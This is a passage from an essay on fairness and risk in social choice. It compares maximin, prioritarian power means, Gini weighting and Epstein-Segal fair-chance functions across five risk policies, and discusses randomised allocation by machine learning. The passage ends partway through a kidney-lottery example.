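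Fleurbaey derives ex post maximin from a version of Hammond's condition and four other axioms. The most important of these says that if two distributions of utility would be equally good if each were certain to occur, then replacing one with the other in a single possible outcome doesn't change the value of the whole gamble. The doubly maximin rule is much less useful here because it can't distinguish between any of the five policies. It would still give Shared Fate a score of 1 if the chance of harm fell to one in a million.

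### Harsanyi's objections

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) begins with a choice between two jobs. One is tedious, badly paid and in New York, where you live. The other is excellent but requires a flight to Chicago, with a tiny chance of a fatal crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, a poor job and death, so it requires you to stay in New York however unlikely a crash is. Anyone who followed the rule consistently could also never cross a street, because a car might hit them.

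This is a decisive objection to the rule that ignores probabilities, but it doesn't apply to ex ante maximin, which multiplies the harm of a crash by its probability. Ex post maximin also uses probabilities, but it has a similar problem when many people face small independent risks. Suppose one policy exposes each of ten million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. About ten people will die on average, and the chance that at least one will die is about 0.99995. Another policy has a 0.99 chance of killing all ten million and otherwise kills nobody. The worst-off person's expected harm is 0.99995 under the first policy and 0.99 under the second, so ex post maximin ranks the second policy higher. Ex post leximin gives the same ranking, because it uses the second worst-off person's harm only to break ties.

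Harsanyi also argues that Rawls's parties can't avoid probabilities. If you must choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, your choice shows which result you treat as at least as likely as the other. Similarly, choosing by maximin amounts to acting as if you were almost certain to be the worst-off person, and Harsanyi sees no justification for that. Moehler argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (2018) that neither man made a technical mistake. In Moehler's reading, Rawls leaves out probabilities to represent autonomy and reciprocity between people, while Harsanyi assumes an equal chance of being anyone to represent an impersonal point of view.

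*Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (Daskal, 2015) traces the dispute to the continuity axiom, which rules out infinite differences in value. If losing a basic liberty were infinitely worse than being poor, it could be rational to refuse even a tiny risk of losing that liberty. Daskal thinks this might support part of Rawls's principle of basic liberties, but not the difference principle. He also doubts that infinite differences in value are common, since people reasonably take tiny risks with things they care about deeply to relieve a headache.

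Harsanyi's other main objection is that maximin can impose huge losses on many people to give one person a tiny benefit. His example is an extremely expensive treatment that would very slightly improve the condition of someone with a severe intellectual disability, but would deny higher education to some of the most gifted students. As he reads it, the difference principle requires the treatment however many students lose out. Ex ante maximin has the same problem with risk. If A faces a 25% risk of harm and 999 other people face none, the rule requires cutting A's risk to 24.9% even if this raises everyone else's risk to 24.9% and the expected number of people harmed from 0.25 to 249.

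Rawls defended this kind of priority by appealing to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a resource she has no prior claim to isn't using her as a means. And if it were, sacrificing A's urgent need to B's minor one would treat A as a means too.

### Leximin, scope and a floor

Leximin can handle one of Harsanyi's own examples. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. But suppose that whoever goes untreated dies, and that utility measures the life each patient has left. The worst-off person then gets nothing either way, so maximin is indifferent. Leximin requires treating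 the healthier patient, because the treated patient would then have decades to live instead of a few months. Harsanyi's result depends on identifying the worst-off person before treatment instead of comparing the outcomes. The expensive treatment case is harder, because the same person is worst off whatever happens and gains slightly from the treatment, so leximin still requires it.

Rawls replied to such cases by limiting the rule's scope. In a passage Harsanyi quotes, Rawls calls maximin "a macro not a micro principle", unsuited to deciding how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi answers that the examples are easy to enlarge, since a national health service also has to choose between the patients who would benefit most and the most hopelessly ill. He asks what number of people could mark the boundary between two sets of moral principles.

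That is a good answer to a limit based on numbers alone, but Rawls also restricted the subject matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, the least advantaged are the lowest income class among people who take part in economic cooperation, and other principles govern care for people with serious disabilities. This protects Rawls from several of Harsanyi's examples, but it also means his theory gives no support to using maximin for medical treatment or the risk of a collision. Harsanyi too accepted a limited role for maximin, as an approximation in fields such as income tax, where it has the advantage of needing little detail about people's utilities.

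Another response is to guarantee everyone a minimum and maximise the sum above it. Rawls discussed a social version, "restricted utility", which protects basic liberties, opportunities and a decent minimum income, and then maximises average utility. He conceded that such views are "much more difficult to argue against", because they already remove the risk of disaster that made maximin reasonable. His main reply was that they lack reciprocity. Once the minimum is secure, the better-off may still gain at the expense of the worst-off, which the difference principle forbids. He also expected endless disagreement about where to set the minimum.

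For the five policies, the floor could be a cap on each person's risk. A cap of 0.5 rules out Single and Cheaper Single, and Lottery and Shared Fate tie for the lowest remaining total. With a cap of 0.8 or more, Cheaper Single again has the lowest total. In the thousand-person case, a cap of 0.5 also avoids trading many expected harms for a tiny reduction in A's risk. A's 25% risk is already under the cap, so the total is lowest when the other 999 people are left alone. But with a cap of 24.95%, A's risk would be slightly too high, and following the rule would again mean accepting 249 expected harms to lower it.

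## Giving extra weight to the worse-off

Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for worse-off people, but large enough benefits for others can still outweigh them. Maximin instead gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, and a cap on risk gives it to anyone whose risk exceeds the cap.

Most philosophers know the view from a lecture by Derek Parfit, although Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, points out that it was already economists' standard account of the value of equality. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) starts with an example from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Parfit puts the first and second child's levels of well-being at 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb, so the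 suburb has the higher total, 34 to 30. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the second child, even though she gains less from the city than her sibling does from the suburb. Parfit's general principle is that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are.

### The formula and its exponent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines a prioritarian rule as one that ranks outcomes by

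g(u1) + g(u2) + ... + g(un),

where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave, which means that its graph keeps rising but gets flatter. The square root is a simple choice. Someone who falls from 4 to 3 then loses √4 − √3 = 0.27 on the transformed scale, while someone who falls from 1 to 0 loses 1. The second loss counts 3.7 times as much, although each person loses one unit of utility. But if four people fall from 4 to 3, they lose 1.07 between them, which is slightly worse than the one fall from 1 to 0. Under maximin, no number of people falling from 4 to 3 could matter that much.

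Many functions are concave, so prioritarianism is a family of rules. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, study the best-known branch of it, the power means, as objectives for AI agents that serve several people. For positive utilities and an exponent p of at most 1, the power mean is

M = ((u1^p + u2^p + ... + un^p) / n)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks options the same way as the sum. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the utilities. As p falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the lowest utility, so the rule approaches maximin. The outer exponent only converts the result back into units of utility. For finite p below 1, the rule ranks options the same way as prioritarianism with g(u) = u^p if p is positive, log u if p is 0, and −u^p if p is negative.

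In *Evaluating risky prospects*, Bovens (2014) works through an example with two people who have 16 and 4. With an exponent of p = 0.5, their square roots average 3, and 3 squared is 9, so it would be just as good for both to have 9. The table repeats the calculation for other exponents. The last column shows how much more a small gain counts when it goes to the person with 4 rather than the person with 16.

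| Exponent p | Equal level as good as 16 and 4 | Relative weight of a small gain at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 2 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 8 | 4 |
| −1 | 6.4 | 16 |
| −∞ (maximin) | 4 | unlimited |

The last column is an exchange rate. With p = 0.5, a small transfer from the better-off person to the worse-off one is an improvement if less than half of it is lost. With p = −1, it is still an improvement if nine-tenths is lost. In general, someone with 1/k of another person's utility gets k^(1−p) times the weight.

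Mild curves don't give Nagel's answer. With Parfit's figures, the suburb still scores higher than the city under both the square-root rule (8 to 7.63) and the geometric mean (15 to 14.1). The city scores higher only when p is below about −0.9, and at that value someone with a tenth of another person's utility gets about 80 times the weight. Parfit warns that his figures look more precise than such comparisons can be, so the example can't determine p. But it suggests that people who share Nagel's reaction may be committed to a steeper curve than they realise. Kim and colleagues also note that a small change in p can sometimes produce a dramatically different policy.

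The five policies don't help in choosing an exponent. Each person ends up with a utility of 0 or 1, which no positive power changes, so a rule that transforms final utilities and then averages over outcomes ranks the policies as the sum does. Transforming expected utilities gives a different ranking. When harms vary in severity, only transforming expected utilities always respects ex ante Pareto.

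### Priority and equality

A parent might also choose the city because the children would be more equal there, which is a different reason. Prioritarians think that a benefit to the second child matters more because of how badly off she is, and would matter just as much if she had no sibling. Parfit's analogy is that people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, and in one sense this is because they are higher up than other people, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

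Egalitarians, in Parfit's sense, think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Suppose someone blinded everybody who can see, without helping the blind. This would remove an inequality, so egalitarians have to admit it would be an improvement in one way, although it would be worse for some people and better for nobody. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection. Prioritarians avoid the objection because they see no value in equality apart from what it does for people.

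Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can say that blinding the sighted would make things much worse overall. Parfit (2012) replies that this isn't enough, because a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better in some respect. Others accept that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect. Parfit's lecture quotes Ake, who holds that imposing a burden on someone who comes into good fortune would, strictly speaking, be just, though other values override that kind of justice. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* defends egalitarianism by arguing that the objection is far less damaging than many have thought.

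The dispute affects the reasons for a ranking more than the ranking itself. A theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy implies that every prioritarian ranking is also a ranking by total utility minus some measure of inequality. For example, under the square-root rule, 16 and 4 are as good as 9 each, so the unequal outcome can be scored as a total of 20 minus a penalty of 2 for inequality. Levelling down to 4 each removes the penalty but lowers the total to 8. An egalitarian would say that this is better in one respect and a prioritarian would say that it is better in none, but both would rank it as worse overall because the score falls from 18 to 8. *Equality versus Priority* (Fleurbaey 2015) likewise argues that some egalitarians and prioritarians may have the same social preferences for different reasons. An engineer can therefore use the formula without taking a side.

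### Weighting people by rank

Other egalitarian rules rank outcomes differently from every prioritarian rule. Broome distinguishes the two kinds by separability, which requires that the ranking of two options not depend on the utility levels of people the choice doesn't affect. He considers rankings that are impartial, place an outcome higher when someone becomes better off and no one becomes worse off, and satisfy the Pigou-Dalton condition, which says that moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided the two don't change places. Broome calls such a ranking prioritarian if it is separable for every group of people, and nonprioritarian otherwise.

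The generalised Gini function fails this test. It lists people from worst-off to best-off and gives each place in the list a fixed weight. Writing u(1) for the lowest utility and u(n) for the highest, the score is

w1u(1) + w2u(2) + ... + wnu(n), with w1 ≥ w2 ≥ ... ≥ wn.

*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) uses a version whose weights add up to 1. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives maximin.

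The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates separability with four people. Two of them could have either 5 each or 10 and 3, and the choice doesn't affect the others. Here are the Gini scores with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

| The two affected people | Others have 5 and 5 | Others have 80 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 17.5 |
| 10 and 3 | 4.7 | 18.2 |

The two affected people have the same options in both columns, but the better option changes. When the others have 5 each, the person with 10 is the best-off of the four, so her gain gets a weight of 0.1. When the others have 80 and 30, she is second from the bottom and her gain gets a weight of 0.3. Under a prioritarian rule, the better option can't change like this. The square-root rule, for instance, ranks 10 and 3 higher in both cases.

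This makes prioritarian rules easier to apply, because a system can ignore anyone its decision doesn't affect. With a Gini rule, counting two rich bystanders can reverse the choice, so somebody has to decide whom to count. Parfit raises a similar difficulty for people who think inequality is bad in itself. On the natural version of their view, which covers everyone who ever lives, it is bad that Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than we are.

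Still, an egalitarian may think that how well off bystanders are should matter. If three people have plenty and one is falling behind, it doesn't seem absurd to think that her position is worse than if all four were struggling. The disagreement is about separability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ranking must be prioritarian if it depends only on people's utilities, treats everyone alike, ranks an outcome higher when someone gains and nobody loses, and satisfies Pigou-Dalton, separability and continuity. Continuity means that a clear preference between two outcomes survives tiny changes in people's utilities. Total utility fails Pigou-Dalton, leximin fails continuity, and the generalised Gini function with strictly decreasing weights fails only separability.

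### Choosing the curve

None of these conditions determines how steep the curve should be. Parfit says that to decide when benefits to the better-off are large enough to outweigh benefits to the worse-off, "we must simply use our judgement". One way to make that judgement is to ask how much of a transfer could be lost before it stopped being worthwhile. But an answer that seems reasonable for two people at similar levels can seem extreme for two people far apart. With p = −1, someone with half of another person's utility gets four times the weight, and someone with a hundredth gets 10,000 times the weight.

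The prioritarian's concave function applies to benefits, not to the money that produced them, so it doesn't double-count the fact that an extra dollar usually helps a poor person more than a rich one. Utilitarians already favour the poor for that reason. Parfit stipulates that each unit in his examples is a roughly equal benefit, so going from 9 to 10 helps someone as much as going from 99 to 100.

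Suppose utility is the square root of wealth and g is the square root of utility. A person with a sixteenth of another's wealth gets four times as much utility from an extra dollar. Each unit of that utility also has twice the moral weight, because her utility is a quarter of the other person's. The dollar therefore counts eight times as much when it goes to her. The factor of four is a claim about how much the money helps, and evidence could overturn it, since some resources do more for people who are already well off. The factor of two is a moral principle about how much that help matters.

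Double counting is a danger when it isn't clear what the numbers measure. In one of Tu and colleagues' applications, the numbers are taxi drivers' earnings after costs. A concave function of these earnings could reflect the diminishing usefulness of money, priority for low earners, or both. If it reflects both, a designer who later replaces earnings with a measure of well-being should make the function less concave, because the new measure already accounts for the diminishing usefulness of money.

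### A scale for utility

The exchange rate also depends on where the utility scale starts. If we shift the zero point so that everyone's utility is 10 higher, the losses from 4 to 3 and from 1 to 0 become losses from 14 to 13 and from 11 to 10. Nothing about the people has changed, but under the square-root rule the second loss now counts only 1.13 times as much as the first, instead of 3.7 times. The sum and the Gini function don't have this problem, because adding the same amount to everyone's utility raises the score of every option equally.

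Power means can behave very strangely when a value is zero. The geometric mean of (0, 1, 1, 1) is 0, the same as for (0, 0, 0, 0), so by this measure lowering one person from 1 to 0 is as bad as lowering all four. If the harm instead lowered people from 2 to 1, the mean would be 1.68 with one person harmed and 1 with all four harmed. Bovens sets zero at the worst outcome that could result from the type of policy being considered. That works for his example of contaminated food, where the worst outcome is death. But if the worst outcome of a policy on night-time noise were a few sleepless nights, tired people would get the same extreme weight as people who die in the food example.

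A deeper doubt is whether there is any scale of well-being for g to transform. As Harsanyi's critics pointed out, von Neumann–Morgenstern utility comes from preferences between gambles and needn't measure well-being. If it does, Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights leads to a plain sum, with no room for a concave function. Broome therefore regards the choice of measure as a central issue in judging whether prioritarianism is credible. He doesn't find it obvious that the utility scale coincides with the scale of well-being. If the goodness of a day depended on the hours spent thinking about deep philosophical problems, one hour for certain might well be better than an even chance of two hours or none. He criticises Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve for assuming that the scales coincide in a paper meant to refute prioritarianism.

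If the scales differ, Harsanyi's approach can supply the curve, as it did when von Neumann–Morgenstern utility was the square root of well-being. *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (Adler and Holtug 2025) gives the general result that if the value of a gamble for each person is the expected value of the same concave function of well-being, that function becomes g. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow objected to letting "the tastes of individuals for gambling" govern the distribution of income (quoted in Broome). Prioritarians can reply that the function describes how good a risky prospect is for someone, whether or not she enjoys gambling. But they still need a measure of well-being that doesn't come from gambles.

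McCarthy thinks the obvious candidates are arbitrary. He rejects counting just noticeable differences for much the same reason as Greaves: a wine connoisseur may care far more about one such difference between two great wines than between two rough ones. He also rejects the priority view as needlessly complex, because it allows exactly the same overall rankings as Harsanyi's premises, which describe them more simply.

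That objection doesn't undermine the rankings themselves, since a designer could keep one and call the transformed numbers utilities. The objection is also much weaker if people can compare benefits without thinking about gambles, as they seem able to do in Nagel's example. Such rough comparisons are enough to make sense of the claim that a smaller benefit should sometimes be chosen over a larger one, but they are unlikely to show whether p should be −0.5 or −1.

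## Giving everyone a fair chance before the outcome is known

Single and Lottery tie under the sum, under ex post leximin and under any prioritarian rule applied to final utilities. But if they had to harm one of four strangers, many people would rather draw lots than pick A. Ex ante egalitarians agree that Lottery is better, because it gives everyone the same chance of escaping the harm.

### Diamond's example

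Peter Diamond raised the point against Harsanyi in 1967. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes his example. A government has one indivisible unit of a good, and society consists of two identical people, A and B. Having the good is worth 1 and not having it is worth 0. The government can give it to A, which produces the utilities (1, 0), or toss a fair coin, which produces (1, 0) or (0, 1). Society has no reason to favour either person, so it is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the toss seems better than giving the good to A outright, because it gives B a chance too.

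No weighted sum can score the coin toss higher than both giving the good to A and giving it to B. If the weights are a for A and b for B, giving the good to A scores a, giving it to B scores b, and the toss scores ½a + ½b. If society is indifferent between the two people, a = b, and the toss scores the same as either. If the weights are unequal, ½a + ½b lies between a and b, so the toss scores lower than giving the good to the favoured person.

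Independence alone, without any summing, makes an impartial society indifferent between the toss and giving the good to A, and between Lottery and Single. According to Segal's *Randomization and Fairness*, Diamond and others find this indifference so obviously wrong that they think it makes the whole utilitarian approach useless.

People have other reasons for drawing lots, and a utilitarian can accept some of them. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because this was the fairest method and partly because nothing else could "guard against partiality and oppression". A utilitarian can accept the second reason, because preventing abuse prevents harm. Epstein and Segal mention another reason, that a lottery spares officials from "playing God". To test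 whether the chance itself matters, we have to imagine a government that is already impartial and doesn't mind choosing. The toss still seems better to many people, though the intuition is probably weaker without those other reasons.

### Claims

Diamond's example doesn't explain why a chance should matter to someone who ends up with nothing. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, argues that a utilitarian approach to the question is inadequate and bases his own answer on the idea of a claim. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, explains that someone has a claim to a good when the reason for giving it to her is also a duty owed to her. Someone who needs an onion for dinner has no claim to most people's onions, but she may have a claim to one from a neighbour she has often helped.

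Broome thinks fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only perfectly fair course is to give it to neither. But that would be a terrible waste, and Broome thinks claims also ought to be satisfied, so one patient should get the kidney even though the unequal outcome isn't perfectly fair. A lottery treats the patients equally in one respect, by giving them the same chance, whereas simply giving the kidney to one of them doesn't treat them equally in any respect.

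Broome calls a chance in a lottery a "surrogate satisfaction" of a person's claim. Critics such as Tim Henning object that a patient who loses the draw hasn't had her claim satisfied at all. Piller thinks these critics misread Broome, and that the lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness because giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally. This reading is easier to defend, since it doesn't require a lost chance to be worth anything to the loser.

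Fairness in this sense is a limited ideal. Piller accepts that a teacher who marked every essay by throwing dice would be perfectly fair to the students, but adds that they could still complain of injustice. Larger benefits can also outweigh fairness. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, holds that when a rescuer can save either one person or five, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but the rescuer should save the five instead.

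### Unequal claims

If one person's claim is stronger than another's, proportionality suggests a lottery weighted by the strength of their claims. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects with a case in which you need a medicine to save your life and I need it to save my little finger. Even if your life matters a thousand times as much as my finger, it seems wrong to give me one chance in a thousand.

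Piller replies that a weighted lottery is a fair procedure but risks an unfair result, and that we have to weigh the fairness of the procedure against that risk. If the claims are in the ratio 51 to 49, cutting the second person's chance from 49% to zero seems worse than the risk that a slightly weaker claim wins. If the ratio is 90 to 10, the first person's claim is nine times as strong, and it would be seriously unfair if she lost, so Piller would give her the good outright. Broome himself recommends lotteries when claims are "equal or roughly equal".

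Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, disagrees even about the close cases, arguing that a lottery's contribution to fairness counts only after fairness in the outcome. On that view, the claim of 51 should always beat the claim of 49. Broome answers that the smallest difference between claims would then outweigh all the fairness a lottery provides, and he thinks fairness is too important to be outweighed so easily. Lazenby could reply that this assumes what is in dispute. But when claims are hard to measure, a gap between 51 and 49 may be only measurement error, which is a good practical reason to treat it as a tie.

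### Epstein and Segal's theorem

Epstein and Segal describe a social ranking that values fair chances but otherwise stays close to Harsanyi's assumptions. Individuals still satisfy the expected utility axioms. Society's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and it ranks one lottery above another if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Epstein and Segal replace society's independence axiom with two axioms about lotteries that society finds equally good.

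1. Mixture symmetry: a mixture that gives p with probability α and q otherwise is as good as one that gives q with probability α and p otherwise.
2. Randomisation preference: if someone strictly prefers p and someone else strictly prefers q, an even chance of each is strictly better than either.

In Diamond's example, mixture symmetry makes a two-thirds chance for A as good as a two-thirds chance for B. Independence would also make both lotteries as good as giving the good to either person outright. The randomisation preference axiom captures Diamond's intuition that a lottery can be better than giving the good outright, but Harsanyi denied in 1975 that lotteries have any such value.

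The theorem is that a ranking satisfies all these conditions if and only if some function W of people's expected utilities represents it, where W is strictly increasing, strictly quasi-concave and quadratic. Strict quasi-concavity means that if two different lists of expected utilities are equally good, the list halfway between them is better than both. A quadratic function is the sum of a constant and multiples of the expected utilities, their squares and their pairwise products.

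To see why quadratic functions appear, imagine slowly raising the probability of p from 0 to 1. People's expected utilities then move in a straight line from their values under q, the list v, to their values under p, the list u. If p and q are equally good, mixture symmetry makes society's ranking along the second half of the line a mirror image of the first half, and randomisation preference puts the peak in the middle. A parabola has this shape, and a quadratic function traces a parabola (or a straight line) along every line. In symbols, any quadratic W satisfies

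W(αu + (1 − α)v) − W((1 − α)u + αv) = (2α − 1)(W(u) − W(v)),

which is 0 when u and v are equally good. The harder half of the proof shows that, apart from relabelling the scores in a way that keeps their order, no other functions will do.

Mixture symmetry is open to question because a similar principle for three lotteries would overturn the result. That principle says that when three equally good lotteries are mixed, swapping the probabilities of any two makes no difference. If the third lottery is the same as the second, it follows that every mixture of the first two is equally good, so tossing a coin to choose between them achieves nothing. Epstein and Segal reply that a third lottery upsets the symmetry between the other two. A designer doesn't need to settle this, because Epstein and Segal also say that any strictly quasi-concave function can express a concern for fair chances.

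For two people, one of their functions is

W = λ(u1² + u2²) + 2u1u2,

with λ at least 0 and below 1. If λ were 1, W would be the square of the sum and would rank options as the sum does. Here are the scores in Diamond's example with λ = 0.5:

| A's chance of the good | B's chance | Sum | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.69 |
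| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The value of λ determines how much risk of wasting the good society would accept to equalize people's chances. With λ = 0.5, giving A and B a chance of about 0.41 each is as good as giving the good to A for certain, even though nobody receives it 18% of the time. With λ = 0.9, society would accept less than a 3% chance of waste.

Maximizing the same function can also lead to weighted lotteries. If the good is worth 1 to A but only 0.9 to B, W is highest when A's chance is about 0.55. If it is worth 0.6 to B, W is highest when A's chance is about 0.81, and if it is worth 0.5 or less, A should get it outright. So if the size of the benefit measures the strength of the claim, the results roughly follow the pattern that Piller defends. However, the chances aren't proportional to the claims, since a proportional lottery would give A a chance of only 0.625 when the good is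 worth 0.6 to B.

### Single, Lottery and the price of equal chances

For the five policies, each person's expected utility is 1 minus her risk. With more than two people, Epstein and Segal's function becomes the square of total expected utility, minus (1 − λ) times the sum of the squared expected utilities. The table compares it with a function that minimises the sum of the squared risks, which also satisfies all their axioms.

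| Policy | Summed expected harm | W with λ = 0.5 (higher is better) | Sum of squared risks (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | 7.50 | 1 |
| Lottery | 1 | 7.88 | 0.25 |
| Shared Fate | 1 | 7.88 | 0.25 |
| Cheaper Single | 0.8 | 8.72 | 0.64 |
| Wider Spread | 1.2 | 6.86 | 0.36 |

Both functions rank Lottery above Single, as Diamond wanted, but they rank Cheaper Single differently. The first ranks it highest, and would do so even with λ = 0. The second ranks it below Lottery and even below Wider Spread, which causes 50% more harm. The axioms favour equal chances when the alternatives are otherwise equally good, but they don't determine how much extra harm to accept for the sake of equal chances.

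Minimising squared risks is equivalent to maximising the sum of a concave function of each person's expected utility, so it is a prioritarian rule that judges people's prospects instead of their final outcomes. Broome credits McCarthy with developing this kind of view, called ex ante prioritarianism, after accepting Diamond's objection.

Unlike either function, Broome's theory of fairness counts Shared Fate as fairer than Lottery, because Shared Fate treats all four people alike in both their chances and what happens to them, while Lottery treats them alike only in their chances. Epstein and Segal's conditions don't allow for this difference, because they still imply Pareto indifference.

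### Scarce places and machine learning

When software ranks job applicants or patients, the job or treatment usually goes to whoever scores highest. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, object that this gives people with slightly weaker claims no chance. If one patient has a 0.51 probability of surviving with a new kidney and another has 0.49, the kidney will always go to the first.

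They turn Broome's theory into two conditions: people with stronger claims must get a higher chance, and everyone with a claim must get some chance. Picking the top scorers fails both, since everyone below the cut-off has no chance, however strong their claim. An unweighted lottery fails the first because it gives everyone the same chance. One lottery that meets both fills the places one at a time, each time giving every remaining candidate a chance equal to her claim's share of the total strength of the remaining claims.

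But a patient with a 1% chance of survival would then sometimes beat one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues take Hooker's objection seriously and propose a partial lottery for such cases. With 1,000 applicants for 250 places, for example, the top 125 might get places outright, while the next 250 enter a weighted draw for the other 125. This is closer to what Broome recommends than a lottery for everyone would be.

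A partial lottery can be nearly as accurate as choosing the top scorers. Jain and colleagues used Swiss records from 2003 to simulate giving unemployment assistance to a quarter of the people in the data. The aim was to reach those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year, as 44% of people in the data did. When the top scorers got the places, 63.3% of places went to this group, averaged over three kinds of model. The partial lottery lowered that figure by 0.8 percentage points.

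They also tried using disagreement between models to decide who should enter the draw. They trained 11 versions of a model on random halves of the training data. Anyone ranked in the top quarter by all the versions got a place outright, and anyone ranked there by only some entered a weighted draw. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, this allocated 32% of places by lot and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Randomising the same number of places near the cut-off lowered it by 0.6 points. With single decision trees, whose predictions vary more, 74% of places went by lot and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Drawing lots among people who were unlike most others in the data lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points, even though it affected only 1% to 3% of places.

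Jain and colleagues' second argument concerns people whom many decision-makers reject. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's hiring tools, so one mistaken score could shut someone out of many jobs. If three employers each interview 25 of the same 100 equally qualified applicants and use the same ranking, 75 applicants never get an interview. If each employer draws lots independently, only about 42 miss out on average. In one of their simulations with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery reduced the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20%, while lowering expected utility by about 2%.

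Diamond's intuition is needed only for the first argument, where a single decision-maker has reliable scores and must choose between two nearly equal claims. The second argument doesn't depend on it, because the lotteries spread the same 75 interviews over more people, which a prioritarian who looks only at final outcomes can also welcome. Coordination would do even better, because only 25 applicants would miss out if each employer passed over those whom another had already interviewed. Gerard Vong's criticism of Broome lends some support to coordination. According to *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (Le Blevennec, 2023), a response to Vong, Vong thinks that treating each draw separately can be unfair when lotteries extend over time.

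Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from randomisation, because a verdict should depend on whether the accusation against the defendant is true, regardless of how strong the cases against other defendants are.

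## Whether a coin flip can make a choice fairer

Preferring a coin toss to an outright gift, as Diamond did, violates the independence axiom. Either the preference is a mistake or the axiom doesn't bind a planner who acts for society. Harsanyi thought the preference was a mistake. In the subtitle of his 1975 reply to Diamond and Sen, he asked whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", meaning from the expected utility axioms.

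Diamond and Sen suggested that the sure-thing principle might hold for a person's own choices but not for social ones. Harsanyi argued that people who act on behalf of others owe them a higher standard of rationality than they need in their private affairs, so if individuals should obey the principle, governments certainly should.

A trustee has less freedom to gamble with a client's savings than with her own, but this supports independence only if rationality requires independence, which Diamond denied. His planner tosses the coin because she thinks she owes B a chance, not because she is careless with other people's interests. People who act for others presumably have to meet higher standards of fairness too.

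Sen had argued, like Diamond, that independence wrongly makes the process of choosing irrelevant, and he answered Harsanyi in 1976. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, suggests that Sen was most troubled that Harsanyi's framework excludes Rawls's maximin principle. That is a separate complaint, because ex post maximin averages over outcomes and so satisfies independence. It is indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the good to A. It violates Pareto indifference. Harsanyi said that anyone who found the sum too inegalitarian should reject Pareto indifference and keep the rationality axioms, although he warned that this would often put equality ahead of people's welfare.

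### Nature's lottery

Harsanyi also argued that valuing artificial lotteries leads to odd policies. Accidents of birth and life history already distribute health and talent at random. In a passage that Epstein and Segal quote, he asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be any fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If lotteries made things fairer, a government with the right technology would seem to have a reason to reshuffle everyone's genes, which few people would think an improvement.

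Sen replied in 1977 that the example is awkward for utilitarians too, since they would have to be indifferent to the reshuffling. Epstein and Segal add a more disturbing case, in which surgeons can swap organs between people without risk or cost. When someone's kidney fails, society can leave her with it, or pick a person at random and force them to swap kidneys with her. Total utility is the same either way, so a utilitarian has no objection to the forced swap.

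Epstein and Segal reply that their axioms support a lottery only between options that society finds equally good. Before anyone has genes, it makes no difference to society who gets which genes, so a random allocation is best, and nature already allocates them randomly. After birth, people no longer have equal claims to the best genes, so a second lottery would make things worse. The same reasoning rules out the forced organ swap.

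This works only if we know which draws count. Suppose one of two people has to go to war, and they differ only in eye colour, one green and the other blue. Someone could say that a rule of drafting the green-eyed person is already a lottery, because nature assigned the eye colours. Epstein and Segal answer that if society is indifferent about which person to draft, it should still hold a draw. But if it has had the green-eyes rule all along and keeps to its plans, it won't be indifferent. Their theory doesn't specify when the process starts or what weight each person has at that point. That is a serious gap, because people with inherited advantages could always claim that nature has already held the draw. A coin that a planner tosses to settle a particular dispute is a much clearer case of a draw that counts.

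### Wanting to flip again

Even a clear case seems to cause trouble once the coin has landed. Suppose A and B have equal claims to one kidney, which is worth 1 to either of them. The planner tosses a coin, and the decision has two stages:

1. If the coin lands tails, B gets the kidney.
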